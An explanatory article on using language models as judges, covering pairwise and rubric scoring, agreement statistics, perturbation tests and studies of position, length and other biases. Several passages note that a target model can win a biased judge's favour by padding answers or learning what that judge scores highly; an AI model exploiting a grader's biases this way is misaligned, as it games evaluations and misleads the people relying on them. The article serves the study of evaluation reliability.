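# Language models as judges: their biases and their use in automated capability elicitation

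## How one language model grades another

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue a piece of writing, and chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. To find out how good a model is, people give it tasks and grade its answers. A few lines of code can grade an answer that is a number or a multiple-choice letter. Code is little use for grading medical advice or a business plan, and human graders are slow and expensive, so researchers often use a second language model instead. This second model is called the judge (or, in many papers, an autograder), and the model it grades is called the target model.

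*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) includes a grading call that shows the whole procedure and one way it can go wrong. The question is how much a man pays in total for five science-fiction novels at $20 each, three history books at $30 each and two philosophy books at $45 each. One target model answered $115 and another $295, but the correct total is $280.

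The question and the two answers, labelled A and B, were put into a fixed template. It began with instructions for the judge, OpenAI's GPT-4, to compare the answers for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to disregard their order and length. GPT-4 was then to write a short explanation and finish with a letter in double square brackets, using A or B for the better answer and C for a tie. Written criteria like these are called a rubric, and this one is very loose.

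GPT-4 declared B correct in the first sentence of its reply. It then calculated $100 for the novels, $90 for the history books and $90 for the philosophy books, gave the sum as $295, and ended with the letter B in brackets. A script finds the brackets and scores only the letter, here as a win for B. A reply without a properly formed verdict counts as an error. In one of the paper's tests, this happened with 2.5% of GPT-3.5's replies and none of GPT-4's.

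When Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same question on its own, it correctly answered $280, so it had reproduced a wrong total it had been shown despite being able to do the sum. They attribute this to the influence of the answers in the prompt. The order of the text may also have mattered, because a language model writes from left to right and here the arithmetic came after a conclusion it had to fit.

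### Three formats

In their survey of the field, *From Generation to Judgment*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) write the general case as R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), where a judge J takes n candidate answers and returns a result R. The bookstore call is an example of pairwise judging (n = 2), in which the judge picks the better of two answers. This suits answers of similar quality, because a direct comparison can reveal a difference too small to change a score. But the result doesn't show how good either answer is. In the bookstore example, it records that the answer of $295 won, but not that both answers were wrong.

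Pairwise judging also requires many more comparisons as the number of models grows. With n models there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs for every question, which is 15 pairs for six models and 4,950 for a hundred. One way to reduce this number is to give every model the same opponent. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) describes an example, *Arena-Hard*, a set of 500 difficult user prompts on which GPT-4 compares each model's answer with a stored answer from another version of GPT-4.

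In absolute scoring (n = 1), the judge grades a single answer, often with a score from 1 to 10 or a pass/fail verdict. The number of judgments therefore grows only in proportion to the number of answers. Zheng and colleagues warn that absolute scores can miss fine differences between two models and are likely to shift more than pairwise results when the judge model changes. In their own data, however, GPT-4's absolute scores, converted into preferences, matched human votes about as well as its pairwise verdicts when ties were excluded, though the absolute scores produced more ties.

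Absolute scoring also lends itself to long rubrics. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, break the grading of a medical or scientific answer into 7 to 20 separate yes/no items, each with a weight. The judge checks the items one by one, and the score is

score = (w₁c₁ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + … + wₖ),

where cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets item j and 0 if it does not, and wⱼ is the weight of that item. The researchers set the weight at 1.0 for essential items, 0.7 for important ones and 0.3 for optional ones. An answer that meets two essential items and an optional one but misses an important one therefore gets 2.3/3.0, or about 0.77. They also tried handing the judge the whole rubric and letting it settle on one overall rating. That worked somewhat better in their experiments, at the price of a score that nobody can take apart afterwards.

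The third format, grading against a reference answer, can be combined with either of the other two. The judge receives a model solution along with the answers and compares them. Zheng and colleagues tested this on ten mathematics questions, each graded twice with the two answers in swapped order, and counted how often GPT-4 called a wrong answer correct. With the ordinary prompt, it did so in 14 of 20 cases. Telling GPT-4 to solve the problem itself before grading reduced the count to 6, and in some of the remaining failures its solution copied a mistake from the answers it was grading. When GPT-4 instead solved the problem in a separate call that did not include the answers, and the researchers pasted that solution into the grading prompt, the count fell to 3.

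Twenty cases is a small sample, but the drop is large and the mechanism is plausible. The judge generated the reference in this experiment, so the method probably helps only with problems that the judge can already solve. A person has to write the reference for harder ones. If a task has many good solutions, a judge given one of them as a reference may mark down the others.

### How the practice arose

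Automatic grading of free text predates language model judges. Li and colleagues trace it back to metrics such as BLEU (2002) and ROUGE (2004), which count the words and phrases that an output shares with a reference text. These metrics are fast and need little computation, but they work badly on open-ended questions, where two good answers may share almost no phrases. Later metrics used small language models to compare texts and worked better, but they still measured qualities such as helpfulness poorly.

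Several groups tried large language models as graders in 2023, and the paper by Zheng and colleagues made the practice standard. It introduced two benchmarks, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena. MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, from writing to mathematics. Chatbot Arena is a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. It collected about 30,000 votes in its first month. The researchers compared GPT-4's judgments of MT-Bench answers with those of 58 people, mostly graduate students. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85% of the time, while two human voters agreed 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%.

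The first pair of numbers, 85% agreement between GPT-4 and people against 81% between people, became the standard argument for using judges, but it makes them look slightly better than they are. If GPT-4's verdict changed when the two answers swapped places, the researchers counted it as a tie. The 85% leaves out those cases and rests on 859 of 1,343 votes. The higher figure also doesn't show that GPT-4 graded better than a person, because a judge can beat the human-to-human figure by siding with the majority, as Zheng and colleagues point out. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three possible pairs of voters agrees, but a judge that picks A agrees with two of the three voters. Agreement also rose from 70% when the target models were evenly matched to nearly 100% when one was much stronger and the verdict was easy.

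These figures are for a model from early 2023. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five later models on 400 of the MT-Bench comparisons. The best agreement with the human votes was 71.0%, counting ties, at about a tenth of a cent per evaluation. The sample and prompts differ from those of 2023, so the gap between 66% and 71% is a poor measure of progress, and the price is probably more informative.

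### Where judges work now

Leaderboards are the most visible use of language models as judges. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes how the company ranks models by a weighted average of nine tests (version 5.0.1). At least four of the tests, which together carry 45% of the weight, use a language model for some or all of the grading. The difficulty of this grading varies a lot. In one test, the judge only checks whether a short answer is equivalent to the correct one. In another, it compares the files that two models produced for a task from a long business project and identifies which analysis goes deeper. Most of the other tests are graded by code, for instance by running a test suite on the target model's program.

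The case for using a model as a judge is even stronger for benchmarks of professional work, where human grading is slow. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, of the kind a lawyer or an engineer might hand to a colleague. Human experts compared the results for a subset of 220 tasks and took over an hour per comparison on average, so the OpenAI team trained a judge to imitate them. The judge agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. The team still recommends human grading and does not treat the judge as a full substitute.

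Judges are also used to train models. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples so that its output comes to resemble them. Vicuna, one of the models that Zheng and colleagues tested, is Meta's LLaMA fine-tuned on conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. In reinforcement learning, the model instead produces its own attempts. Each attempt receives a numerical score, called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

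In mathematics and programming, code can compute the reward by checking the answer. For other tasks, developers have mostly relied on a reward model, a separate model trained on large numbers of human preferences. Sodhi, Li and colleagues explain in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (2026) that it is hard to tell what such a model has learned to reward, whereas anyone can read and edit a judge's rubric. But developers have usually checked the rubric against only a small set of human preferences.

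Gunjal and colleagues used a judge's grades to train a small target model, Qwen2.5-7B. The target model wrote 16 answers to each training question, and GPT-4o-mini graded each answer against that question's rubric. The training algorithm then used the grades as rewards to update the target model before the next round. Such judging can be cheap. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a bill of about $12 for 50 training steps in a similar, smaller experiment.

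On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the trained model scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than a model trained on plain 1-to-10 ratings. GPT-4o-mini did the grading in that test as well, so some of the gain could come from learning to produce answers that this particular judge scores highly. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the gain was up to 7%. The two tests measure different things, so little can be concluded from the difference between the gains. The GPQA-Diamond result is still safer evidence that the model itself improved, because that test has an answer key.

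The stakes are highest when language models grade tests of dangerous capabilities. A government that wants to know whether a model could guide someone through risky laboratory work needs to grade long plans for which no answer key exists. *Long-Form Tasks*, by Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, describes how the UK's AI Security Institute did this with models from the autumn of 2024. The published example is a harmless task, writing instructions for making a petunia resistant to a pesticide without letting the new gene spread to other plants. Experts wrote a rubric with levels from 0 to 10, in which each level includes all the requirements of the levels below. The judge starts at the bottom and stops at the first level whose requirements the plan fails to meet. It grades every plan ten times, and the median is the plan's score. A plan that scores 5 or more is "feasible", meaning that it lacks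 no fundamental component.

By this measure, 86% of the plans from OpenAI's o1-preview were feasible. The institute then had human experts regrade a small sample of the plans that the judge had called feasible, and the experts lowered the scores of more than 70% of them. The report does not say how many fell below 5. A common reason was that the rubric required a plan to name the vector, the piece of DNA that carries the new gene into the plant, but the judge accepted generic descriptions. The experts followed the same rubric closely. Taking the median of ten gradings did not correct the judge's leniency, because a median evens out random errors but not consistent ones.

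The experts also checked only plans that the judge had accepted, so they could not have found a good plan that it had wrongly rejected. Pencharz and colleagues expect such cases, because the judge gives a low score to any valid method that the rubric's writers did not think of.

Anyone who adds up three numbers can spot GPT-4's mistake over the bookstore bill, but nobody needs a judge for a sum like that. People use judges when there is no answer key and experts cost too much, so they also lack a key or experts to check the judge. A judge's errors do not simply average out, since some judges favour an answer for its place in the prompt, its length or its author. The same problems arise in elicitation, the attempt to draw out the best performance a model can reach, where a judge may have to decide whether an ability has appeared at all.

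## Measuring a judge's errors

A judge's errors are partly noise and partly bias. Noise is variation in the judge's verdicts between runs on the same prompt. Bias is a shift caused by something irrelevant to quality, such as an invented citation, and it persists however often the judge runs. Suppose an answer deserves a 6 and the judge's scores scatter around 7 with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging ten runs reduces the standard deviation to about 0.3, but the average still centres on 7.

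Noise arises because a language model usually picks each word partly at random. A setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, cite earlier tests in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% at temperature 1. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, found that scores varied so much between runs that the paper calls them "almost arbitrary in the worst case".

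Test-retest consistency is how much a judge agrees with itself when it grades the same items again. It is easy to measure because it requires no human labels, but it can't reveal bias, since a judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly consistent. Zheng and colleagues warned in 2023 that high consistency may not mean high accuracy. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) models a judge's consistency separately from its alignment with people.

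Repeating a judgment also can't show whether the judge follows its rubric. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) therefore measure how much of a judge's overall verdict the rubric explains. They argue that a loosely designed benchmark can produce a ranking that looks very certain but is mostly noise.

### Agreement beyond chance

The usual check on a judge is exact agreement, the share of items on which it gives the same verdict as a human grader. This number can be high even when the verdicts carry almost no information. Suppose a judge and a human grader each pass 90 of 100 answers, and they agree on 84:

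| | Human passes | Human fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| Judge fails | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

If both had passed 90% of the answers at random, they would both pass 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of them and both fail 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. They would therefore agree on 82% by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how far the agreement exceeds chance, as a fraction of the most it could:

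κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.11,

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and a kappa of 0 means no more than chance.

If the human verdicts in the table are correct, this judge's detection rate, the share of real successes that it marks as successes, is 82/90, or 91%. Its false success rate, the share of failures that it marks as successes, is 8/10, or 80%. This high false success rate barely lowers exact agreement because only 10 of the 100 answers are failures.

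Kappa also has a weakness, because it depends on the proportion of answers that are good. Suppose a better judge has a detection rate of 90% and a false success rate of 10%. If half the answers are good, its kappa is 0.80. If 90% of them are good, its kappa falls to 0.59, although the judge is the same and still agrees with the human 90% of the time. In elicitation, there may be hundreds of failed attempts for every real success, so kappa from a balanced test set is a poor guide to the judge's performance there. The detection rate and the false success rate are more useful, provided that the test set contains the kinds of failure that occur in elicitation.

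### The perturbation test

None of these numbers shows why a judge errs. To look for a bias, researchers run a perturbation test. They take answers the judge has already graded, change one feature that shouldn't affect the verdict, run the judge again, and count how many verdicts change.

In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) automated this test in a framework called CALM and applied it to twelve biases. In one of their examples, two answers correctly give the dot product of two vectors as 11. A language model then edits the weaker answer to cite an invented textbook. An unbiased judge should still prefer the other answer.

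Noise would flip some verdicts even without an edit, so Ye and colleagues also ran each judge a second time on the unchanged prompt. They call the share of verdicts that stay the same on this second run the consistency rate, and the share that stay the same after the edit the robustness rate. The gap between the two measures bias better than the robustness rate alone. The table gives the lowest and highest rates among six judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5.

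| Bias | What changes | Same verdict after the change | Same verdict on repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | The answers swap places | 56.6–83.2% | 85.6–92.5% |
| Length | An answer gets longer without new content | 88.4–97.7% | 97.0–99.9% |
| Model name | The answers carry the names of known models | 83.5–87.7% | 85.6–92.5% |
| Bandwagon | The prompt claims that most people prefer one answer | 61.0–79.1% | 85.6–92.5% |
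| Distraction | The prompt adds an irrelevant detail | 71.3–87.8% | 85.6–92.5% |
| Authority | An answer gains an invented citation | 66.2–86.5% | 85.6–92.5% |
| Tone | An answer becomes emotional | 65.1–80.4% | 97.0–99.9% |
| Identity | The prompt assigns an answer's author to a social group | 67.9–91.4% | 85.6–92.5% |
| Fallacy oversight | An answer's reasoning contains a logical error | 91.7–98.5% | 97.0–99.9% |
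| Step-by-step reasoning | The judge reasons before its verdict | Accuracy used instead | – |
| Self-preference | The judge scores its own answers | Scores used instead | – |
| Refinement | The judge learns that an answer is a revision | Scores used instead | – |

Some of these results would be misleading without the last column. Adding model names to the answers had no visible effect on GPT-4-Turbo, which kept 85.8% of its verdicts with the names and 85.6% when nothing changed. The first figure alone would suggest that the names changed about one verdict in seven. Tone did have an effect. On the factual questions that Ye and colleagues used for this test, GPT-4-Turbo repeated 99.0% of its verdicts when nothing changed but kept only 65.3% after an emotional rewrite, so about a third of the verdicts depended on the tone.

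Whether this is a bias depends on the rubric. One sample rewrite adds "it ruthlessly reveals the cruelty of reality" to a comparison of two decimals. A judge instructed to reward helpful answers has some reason to mark that down, but a judge that should only check the arithmetic does not. Fallacy oversight fits the test even less well, because a logical error is a real defect and a judge that keeps its verdict despite the error may have missed it.

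### An audit of 21 judges

Norman and colleagues measured noise, bias and agreement together. In March and April 2026, they ran 21 models from nine providers as judges and collected about 541,000 judgments on three benchmarks. The models ranged from the small Qwen 3 8B to some of that spring's strongest, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. MT-Bench supplied 2,391 comparisons with human votes. JudgeBench has 350 pairs labelled for objective correctness, and RewardBench has 2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer.

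The audit had three protocols:

- **Agreement.** The judge graded each item once, and the researchers compared its verdict with the label.
- **Consistency.** The judge graded each item three to five times in both orders, at temperature 0. The researchers switched off caching, which could otherwise have returned a stored verdict in place of a new one.
- **Bias.** The judge saw each MT-Bench pair in both orders, and the researchers checked whether its verdicts followed the position or the length of the answers.

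On MT-Bench, exact agreement exceeded kappa by 33.8 to 41.3 percentage points for every judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, at only 0.511, though it matched the human votes 84.9% of the time. Chance agreement, which Norman and colleagues give as the explanation, can't account for the whole gap. They describe the three possible labels (A, B and tie) as balanced, which puts chance agreement at about a third. An agreement of 0.849 would then give a kappa of (0.849 − 0.333)/0.667 = 0.77.

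Ties probably account for much of the rest. Exact agreement in the audit leaves out every comparison that people called a tie, while kappa appears to include them. Ties are hard for judges to match, and GPT-4's agreement with people in 2023 was also much lower when ties were included. On RewardBench, where every pair has a winner, the formula gives a kappa of about 0.91 for Gemini 3.1 Pro's 95.6% agreement, close to the 0.898 that the audit reports. The large gap on MT-Bench is a good reason to distrust a headline such as "85% agreement", but it reflects both chance agreement and the exclusion of ties.

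Kappa can also fail completely on RewardBench, because a standard way of loading the benchmark puts every preferred answer in position A. If a judge picks A in 93% of cases, its agreement is 93%, but the agreement expected by chance is also 93% because the correct label is always A. Kappa is therefore 0 however good the judge is. Norman and colleagues had to shuffle the positions to make kappa informative, and it then ranged from 0.616 to 0.898.

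The best judge on one benchmark was often mediocre on another. The abstract reports ranking shifts of up to 14 places, but the paper's table shows one of 15, with Llama 3.3 70B fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. The shifts are partly due to how close the scores are on MT-Bench, where all 21 judges have a kappa between 0.376 and 0.511, compared with 0.271 to 0.875 on JudgeBench. A tiny difference on MT-Bench can therefore move a judge several places. Even on a fixed benchmark, an error rate applies only to the judge it was measured on. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, point out that scores can change when researchers replace the judge but keep the same answers.

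The audit's clearest result is that a judge can be both consistent and biased. Qwen 3 8B had the highest test-retest consistency on MT-Bench, 0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but also the strongest position bias, 0.192. Position bias here is the distance between position A's share of wins and one half, so one position won about 69% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the second-highest consistency, 0.988, and a position bias of 0.125, so choosing a judge by consistency alone would have favored these two.

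Counting flips is also not enough to measure position bias. A third judge, MiniMax M2.7, changed 18.1% of its verdicts when the answers swapped places, almost as many as Qwen 3 8B (18.9%). But its position bias was only 0.020, because its flips favoured A about as often as B. Its test-retest consistency was also lower, at 0.888, so many of the flips were probably noise. Averaging over repeated runs would help with MiniMax M2.7 but not with Qwen 3 8B.

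Length bias looked negligible. Norman and colleagues found that the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. They warn that this holds for one rubric and one way of measuring. A correlation is also weaker evidence than a perturbation test, since longer answers may differ from shorter ones in quality too. The researchers suppressed the built-in reasoning of seven models, and judges that reason first may behave differently.

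### Searching for biases nobody has named

A perturbation test can find only a bias that someone has thought of. Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BIASSCOPE*, tried to remove this limit by having a language model propose new candidates. Their method, BiasScope, starts from seven known biases and repeats a loop of up to four rounds:

1. A large model, Qwen2.5-72B, rewrites the rejected answers in RewardBench so that each one displays a known bias but stays wrong.
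2. The judge compares the pairs and explains its choices.
3. Where the judge picks the wrong answer, the researchers ask it to justify the mistake in more depth.
4. The large model reads these justifications, names the biases it finds in them and merges duplicates.
5. For each new candidate, the large model rewrites the rejected answers in JudgeBench to display that bias. If the judge's error rate rises, the candidate joins the list for the next round.

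The fifth step is essential because a judge's explanation of its own mistake may have little to do with the cause. The biases that survived this step include a preference for new or unusual information and a preference for answers that repeat the source text word for word, even when a paraphrase is as good or better.

Lai and colleagues ran the loop on seven small open models and found between 14 and 48 biases in each. Rewriting the wrong answers raised the judges' average error rate on JudgeBench by 6.9 percentage points, from about 42% to 49%.

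Both results are probably too high. A candidate passed if it raised the error rate at all, and some rewrites will do that by chance. The average then covers only the candidates that passed, measured on the same benchmark that selected them. Qwen2.5-1.5B, the judge with 48 biases, had an error rate of 48.6% before any rewriting, barely better than chance, so some of those biases may well be noise.

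The rewrites also made the wrong answers longer, and length alone could have swayed the judges. Lai and colleagues checked this on RewardBench with two of the judges. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rewrites raised the error rate from 24.9% to 46.4%, but it fell to 27.9% when the researchers cut the rewritten answers to roughly their original length. For Mistral 7B, the figures were 34.7%, 54.7% and 36.1%. Because some of the effect remained, they conclude that length was not the main cause, but the cuts had removed about nine-tenths of the effect. Cutting an answer can also lower the error rate by removing the biased passage or making the answer look unfinished, so length probably accounts for less than nine-tenths, but this test can't rule out that it accounts for most of the effect.

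A second experiment is more convincing on this point. Lai and colleagues used ten of the biases to write 6,200 new versions of JudgeBench items and kept those for which another model, Qwen3-32B, chose the wrong answer in both answer orders. After human checks, 1,178 items remained, which form JudgeBench-Pro. Their wrong answers were only 8.4% longer than the originals. Four of five strong models did no better than guessing on this set. GPT-4o chose the wrong answer 74.7% of the time, while the best of the five, Doubao-Seed-1.6, did so 20.4% of the time.

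The researchers selected items that had already fooled one judge, so these rates do not measure how often judges fail in ordinary use. But the failures do carry over between models, because the ten biases came from Qwen2.5-1.5B, by far the smallest model in the study, and still misled much stronger judges from other companies.

### When people share the bias

JudgeBench suits this kind of search because its labels record which answer is correct. Most judges are used on tasks without such labels, so their developers compare them with human graders instead. This comparison misses any bias the graders share with the judge. Suppose the longer of two answers is better in 60 pairs out of 100, and both the judge and the human always choose the longer one. They agree on every pair, and if the longer answers are spread evenly over both positions, kappa is 1, even though 40 of the judge's verdicts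 are wrong. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance, but not for agreement caused by a shared bias.

A judge could agree with people much of the time without assessing the content of the answers. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built predictors that used only the surface form of the answers and tested them on five public sets of labels. The predictors reproduced between 55% and 67% of the labels, including 67.4% of MT-Bench's human votes. This does not prove that the voters were biased, since good answers may also tend to look a certain way.

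Removing one such pattern can create another. To control for length, RewardBench requires that the preferred answer be no longer than the rejected one. Chen and colleagues found that always choosing the shorter answer gets 59.7% of the pairs right.

An answer key can reveal differences between judges that human votes don't show. In the audit by Norman and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people almost equally often on MT-Bench, at 84.1% and 84.9%. On JudgeBench, which has an answer key, Llama chose the correct answer 66.4% of the time and Gemini 96.4%, a 30-point difference that the human votes alone would not have revealed. The two benchmarks contain different tasks, so a bias that judges share with people need not be the reason.

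A perturbation test also avoids the problem, because it compares a judge's verdicts before and after an edit. If padding an answer flips the verdict, the test reveals a bias regardless of what human voters would have preferred. But a judge that gave every answer the same verdict would pass every such test. Chen and colleagues therefore added edits that should change the verdict. Their judges had to decide whether a scientific claim went further than its evidence. Some edits widened the claim, for instance from one river basin to all basins, and others made it more certain, such as by deleting "may".

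Across four subject areas, the seven judges were much better at ignoring harmless edits than at noticing important ones. Their verdicts stayed the same after 94.5% of the harmless edits, but changed after only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed them. Deleting a hedge such as "may" changed the verdict in 21.0% of cases, while extending the claim to another domain did so in 44.5%. Some of the insensitivity may come from how the researchers measured verdicts. They asked each judge for a graded score and set the cut-off between verdicts themselves, so an edit that moved the score without crossing the cut-off counted as missed.

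People still have to decide which edits are harmless, and Chen and colleagues struggled to do this for edits that lengthen a text. The model that wrote their padding added phrases such as "as is well known", which look like filler but add a claim. In a first batch of 46 padded sentences, at least two of the three human annotators thought the claim had changed in 31. A filter for such phrases reduced this to 5, but the annotators still disagreed about whether describing something already in the sentence more precisely changes its claim. The researchers dropped both kinds of lengthening edit from the test, so the 94.5% covers changes of format, style and word order, but not length.

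## Biases from order, length and presentation

Swapping two answers is the simplest perturbation test, because it leaves their wording unchanged, so nobody has to decide whether an edit is harmless. It detects position bias, a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the prompt. In the bookstore example, GPT-4 saw the $115 answer as A and the $295 answer as B, and chose B. A swap test would repeat the call with the $295 answer as A and the $115 answer as B. If GPT-4 chose B again, instead of A, it would have switched to the $115 answer although only the order had changed.

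### Order

A single switch may also be noise, so Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Judging the Judges*, measured noise and position bias separately. They tested 15 judges from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families on 22 tasks, eight from MT-Bench and 14 from DevBench, a software development benchmark. About 40 models wrote the answers, and the judges compared each answer with a fixed opponent in both orders. The abstract reports over 150,000 evaluations in total.

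Repetition stability is a measure of test-retest consistency, the share of repeated calls that return the judge's most common verdict. Position consistency is the share of pairs in which the same answer wins in both orders. Preference fairness adds the direction of the bias. If the first position wins both times in p pairs, the second position wins both times in r pairs, and there are n pairs in all, then

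preference fairness = (r − p) / n.

The paper's formula is longer but reduces to this when every inconsistent pair is one of these two types. Suppose a judge is inconsistent on 20 of 100 pairs, favouring the second position in 15 and the first in 5. Its position consistency is 0.80 and its preference fairness is +0.10. With a 10–10 split, its consistency would still be 0.80, but its preference fairness would be 0.

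The table shows five of the judges, with the MT-Bench result before the slash and the DevBench result after it.

| Judge | Repetition stability | Position consistency | Preference fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.97 / 0.97 | 0.82 / 0.83 | +0.02 / −0.13 |
| GPT-4o | 1.00 / 0.98 | 0.76 / 0.80 | −0.12 / −0.12 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.96 / 0.95 | 0.82 / 0.76 | +0.01 / +0.22 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.57 / 0.23 | +0.18 / +0.75 |
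| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.96 / 0.99 | 0.80 / 0.89 | −0.05 / −0.03 |

When the answers swapped places, GPT-4o was inconsistent on 24% of MT-Bench pairs. Noise can't explain this, because the model gave practically the same verdict every time it saw the same prompt. Claude 3 Haiku was inconsistent on 77% of DevBench pairs, and nearly all of those verdicts favoured whichever answer came second.

The direction of the bias also varied. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was almost neutral on MT-Bench but favoured the second position on DevBench, while GPT-4 favoured the first. Shi and colleagues attribute such changes to the tasks. The tie option may also have contributed, because judges could declare a tie on DevBench but had to name a winner on MT-Bench.

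Results for a newer model, Claude Haiku 4.5, show that a judge's position bias on one task is a poor guide to its bias on another. In the audit by Norman and colleagues, three Anthropic judges, including Claude Haiku 4.5, had an average position bias of only 0.020, the lowest for any provider. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports swap tests on SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 gave conflicting verdicts on 908 pairs. The second position won both times in 794 of them and the first position in just one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only 142 conflicts on the same data, with the second position favoured in 68 and the first in 38. A judge therefore needs a new swap test for each new task.

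Small judges can fail the test on most pairs. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), Llama 3 8B gave conflicting verdicts on 76.2% of 1,120 pairs, compared with 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. These rates reflect both position bias and noise.

Shi and colleagues found that judges were most consistent when one answer was much better than the other. They measured the quality gap as the distance between a target model's win rate and 50%, counting a tie or an inconsistent pair as half a win. This definition builds in some of the relationship, because a large gap is possible only when consistency is high. If a judge is inconsistent on 40% of pairs, for example, the win rate cannot exceed 60% + 20% = 80%, so the gap cannot exceed 30 points. The finding is still plausible, because when a judge detects little difference in quality, little besides order is left to determine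 its verdict. Human ratings of the answers would have been a better test. If the finding holds, order matters most in close comparisons, which are the ones pairwise judging is supposed to settle.

Prompt length hardly affected consistency, but adding a third answer did. With three answers, GPT-4o picked the same winner in all three orders 68% of the time. GPT-3.5-Turbo's consistency fell from 70% with two answers to 34% with three. Part of the drop is expected because three verdicts have to match instead of two.

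*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) adapts the swap test to absolute scoring, where the judge grades one answer at a time, by changing the order in which the rubric lists its scores. For a five-point rubric, the judge grades each answer under ten orderings, so that every score appears equally often in every position.

### Length

Length bias is a judge's tendency to favour an answer because it is longer. Zheng and colleagues tested for it in 2023 by padding 23 answers with repetitive lists, and found that GPT-4 favoured the padded answers much less often than the other judges did. If a leaderboard uses a judge with this bias, a model can rank higher by writing longer answers.

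AlpacaEval, which uses a judge to compare each target model's answers with those of a baseline model, had this problem. In 2024, Dubois, Galambosi, Liang and Hashimoto introduced a length-controlled win rate, which *FairJudge* (2026) cites as a response to length bias. The method fits a regression to the judge's verdicts. In simplified form,

P(win) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bd)),

where d is the difference in length between the two answers, b is the effect of that difference, and a is the target model's advantage at equal length. The full version also accounts for the difficulty of each instruction. Setting d to 0 gives the win rate the regression predicts for answers of equal length. If a is 0 and bd is 0.85, for instance, the raw win rate is 70% but the length-controlled win rate is 50%.

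The regression can't separate the effect of the extra words from the effect of their content. If a model's longer answers win because they explain more, setting d to 0 takes away credit the model deserved. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes a 2024 analysis that split the win rate into a part independent of length and a part that depends on the amount of information, and attributed the advantage of longer answers mainly to the information.

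Soumik tested whether judges prefer longer answers when the extra length is padding and when it is useful content. In the first test, judges compared an answer with a padded version of itself, so a judge going by quality should have called a tie or slightly preferred the original. Gemini Pro, Gemini Flash and Llama favoured the padded version, with scores of +0.40, +0.24 and +0.44, where 0 means no preference. In the second test, judges compared a complete answer with a truncated one, and the same three models chose the complete answer, which was better, in 88% to 100% of cases.

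The second result could mean that these judges recognise completeness, as Soumik concludes, or that they simply choose the longer answer, which would produce the same results in both tests. Only Claude's results separate length from quality, because Claude slightly preferred the unpadded answers (−0.12) but chose the complete answer over the truncated one 96% of the time.

Even a preference for real information can mislead a judge, because the more informative answer may be wrong. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) examines this with judges that grade answers about images. In the original data, the more informative answer was wrong in 32% of the pairs of answers, and the judges were right more than 65% of the time. When the researchers rebalanced the data so that the more informative answer was wrong in half the pairs, accuracy fell to slightly above chance. These results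 are close to those of a judge that ignores the image and always chooses the more informative answer, which would score 68% before rebalancing and 50% after.

The same paper measures length bias as a judge's accuracy when the better answer is longer minus its accuracy when the better answer is shorter, so a judge that favours short answers gets a negative number. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, and the same measure can be applied to its results. An older model, DeBERTa, has a length bias of +34 percentage points, but the other four have biases between −8 and −25. AllenAI's model chose the correct solution 81.2% of the time when it was the concise one, but only 56.2% when it was the verbose one. These numbers may not carry over to prompted judges, but they do show that a fixed penalty for length could make a grader's errors worse.

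Norman and colleagues found a near-zero length effect in 21 judges, but they compared ordinary MT-Bench answers, whereas Soumik padded answers on purpose. The two results are compatible because a judge could show little length bias on ordinary answers and still be easy to fool with padding. This matters when the judge's verdicts are used to train the target model.

### Format, style and language

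Simple formatting changes seem to matter less. They had little effect on the judges Chen and colleagues tested, but those judges were checking single sentences, which have little room for headings or bullet points.

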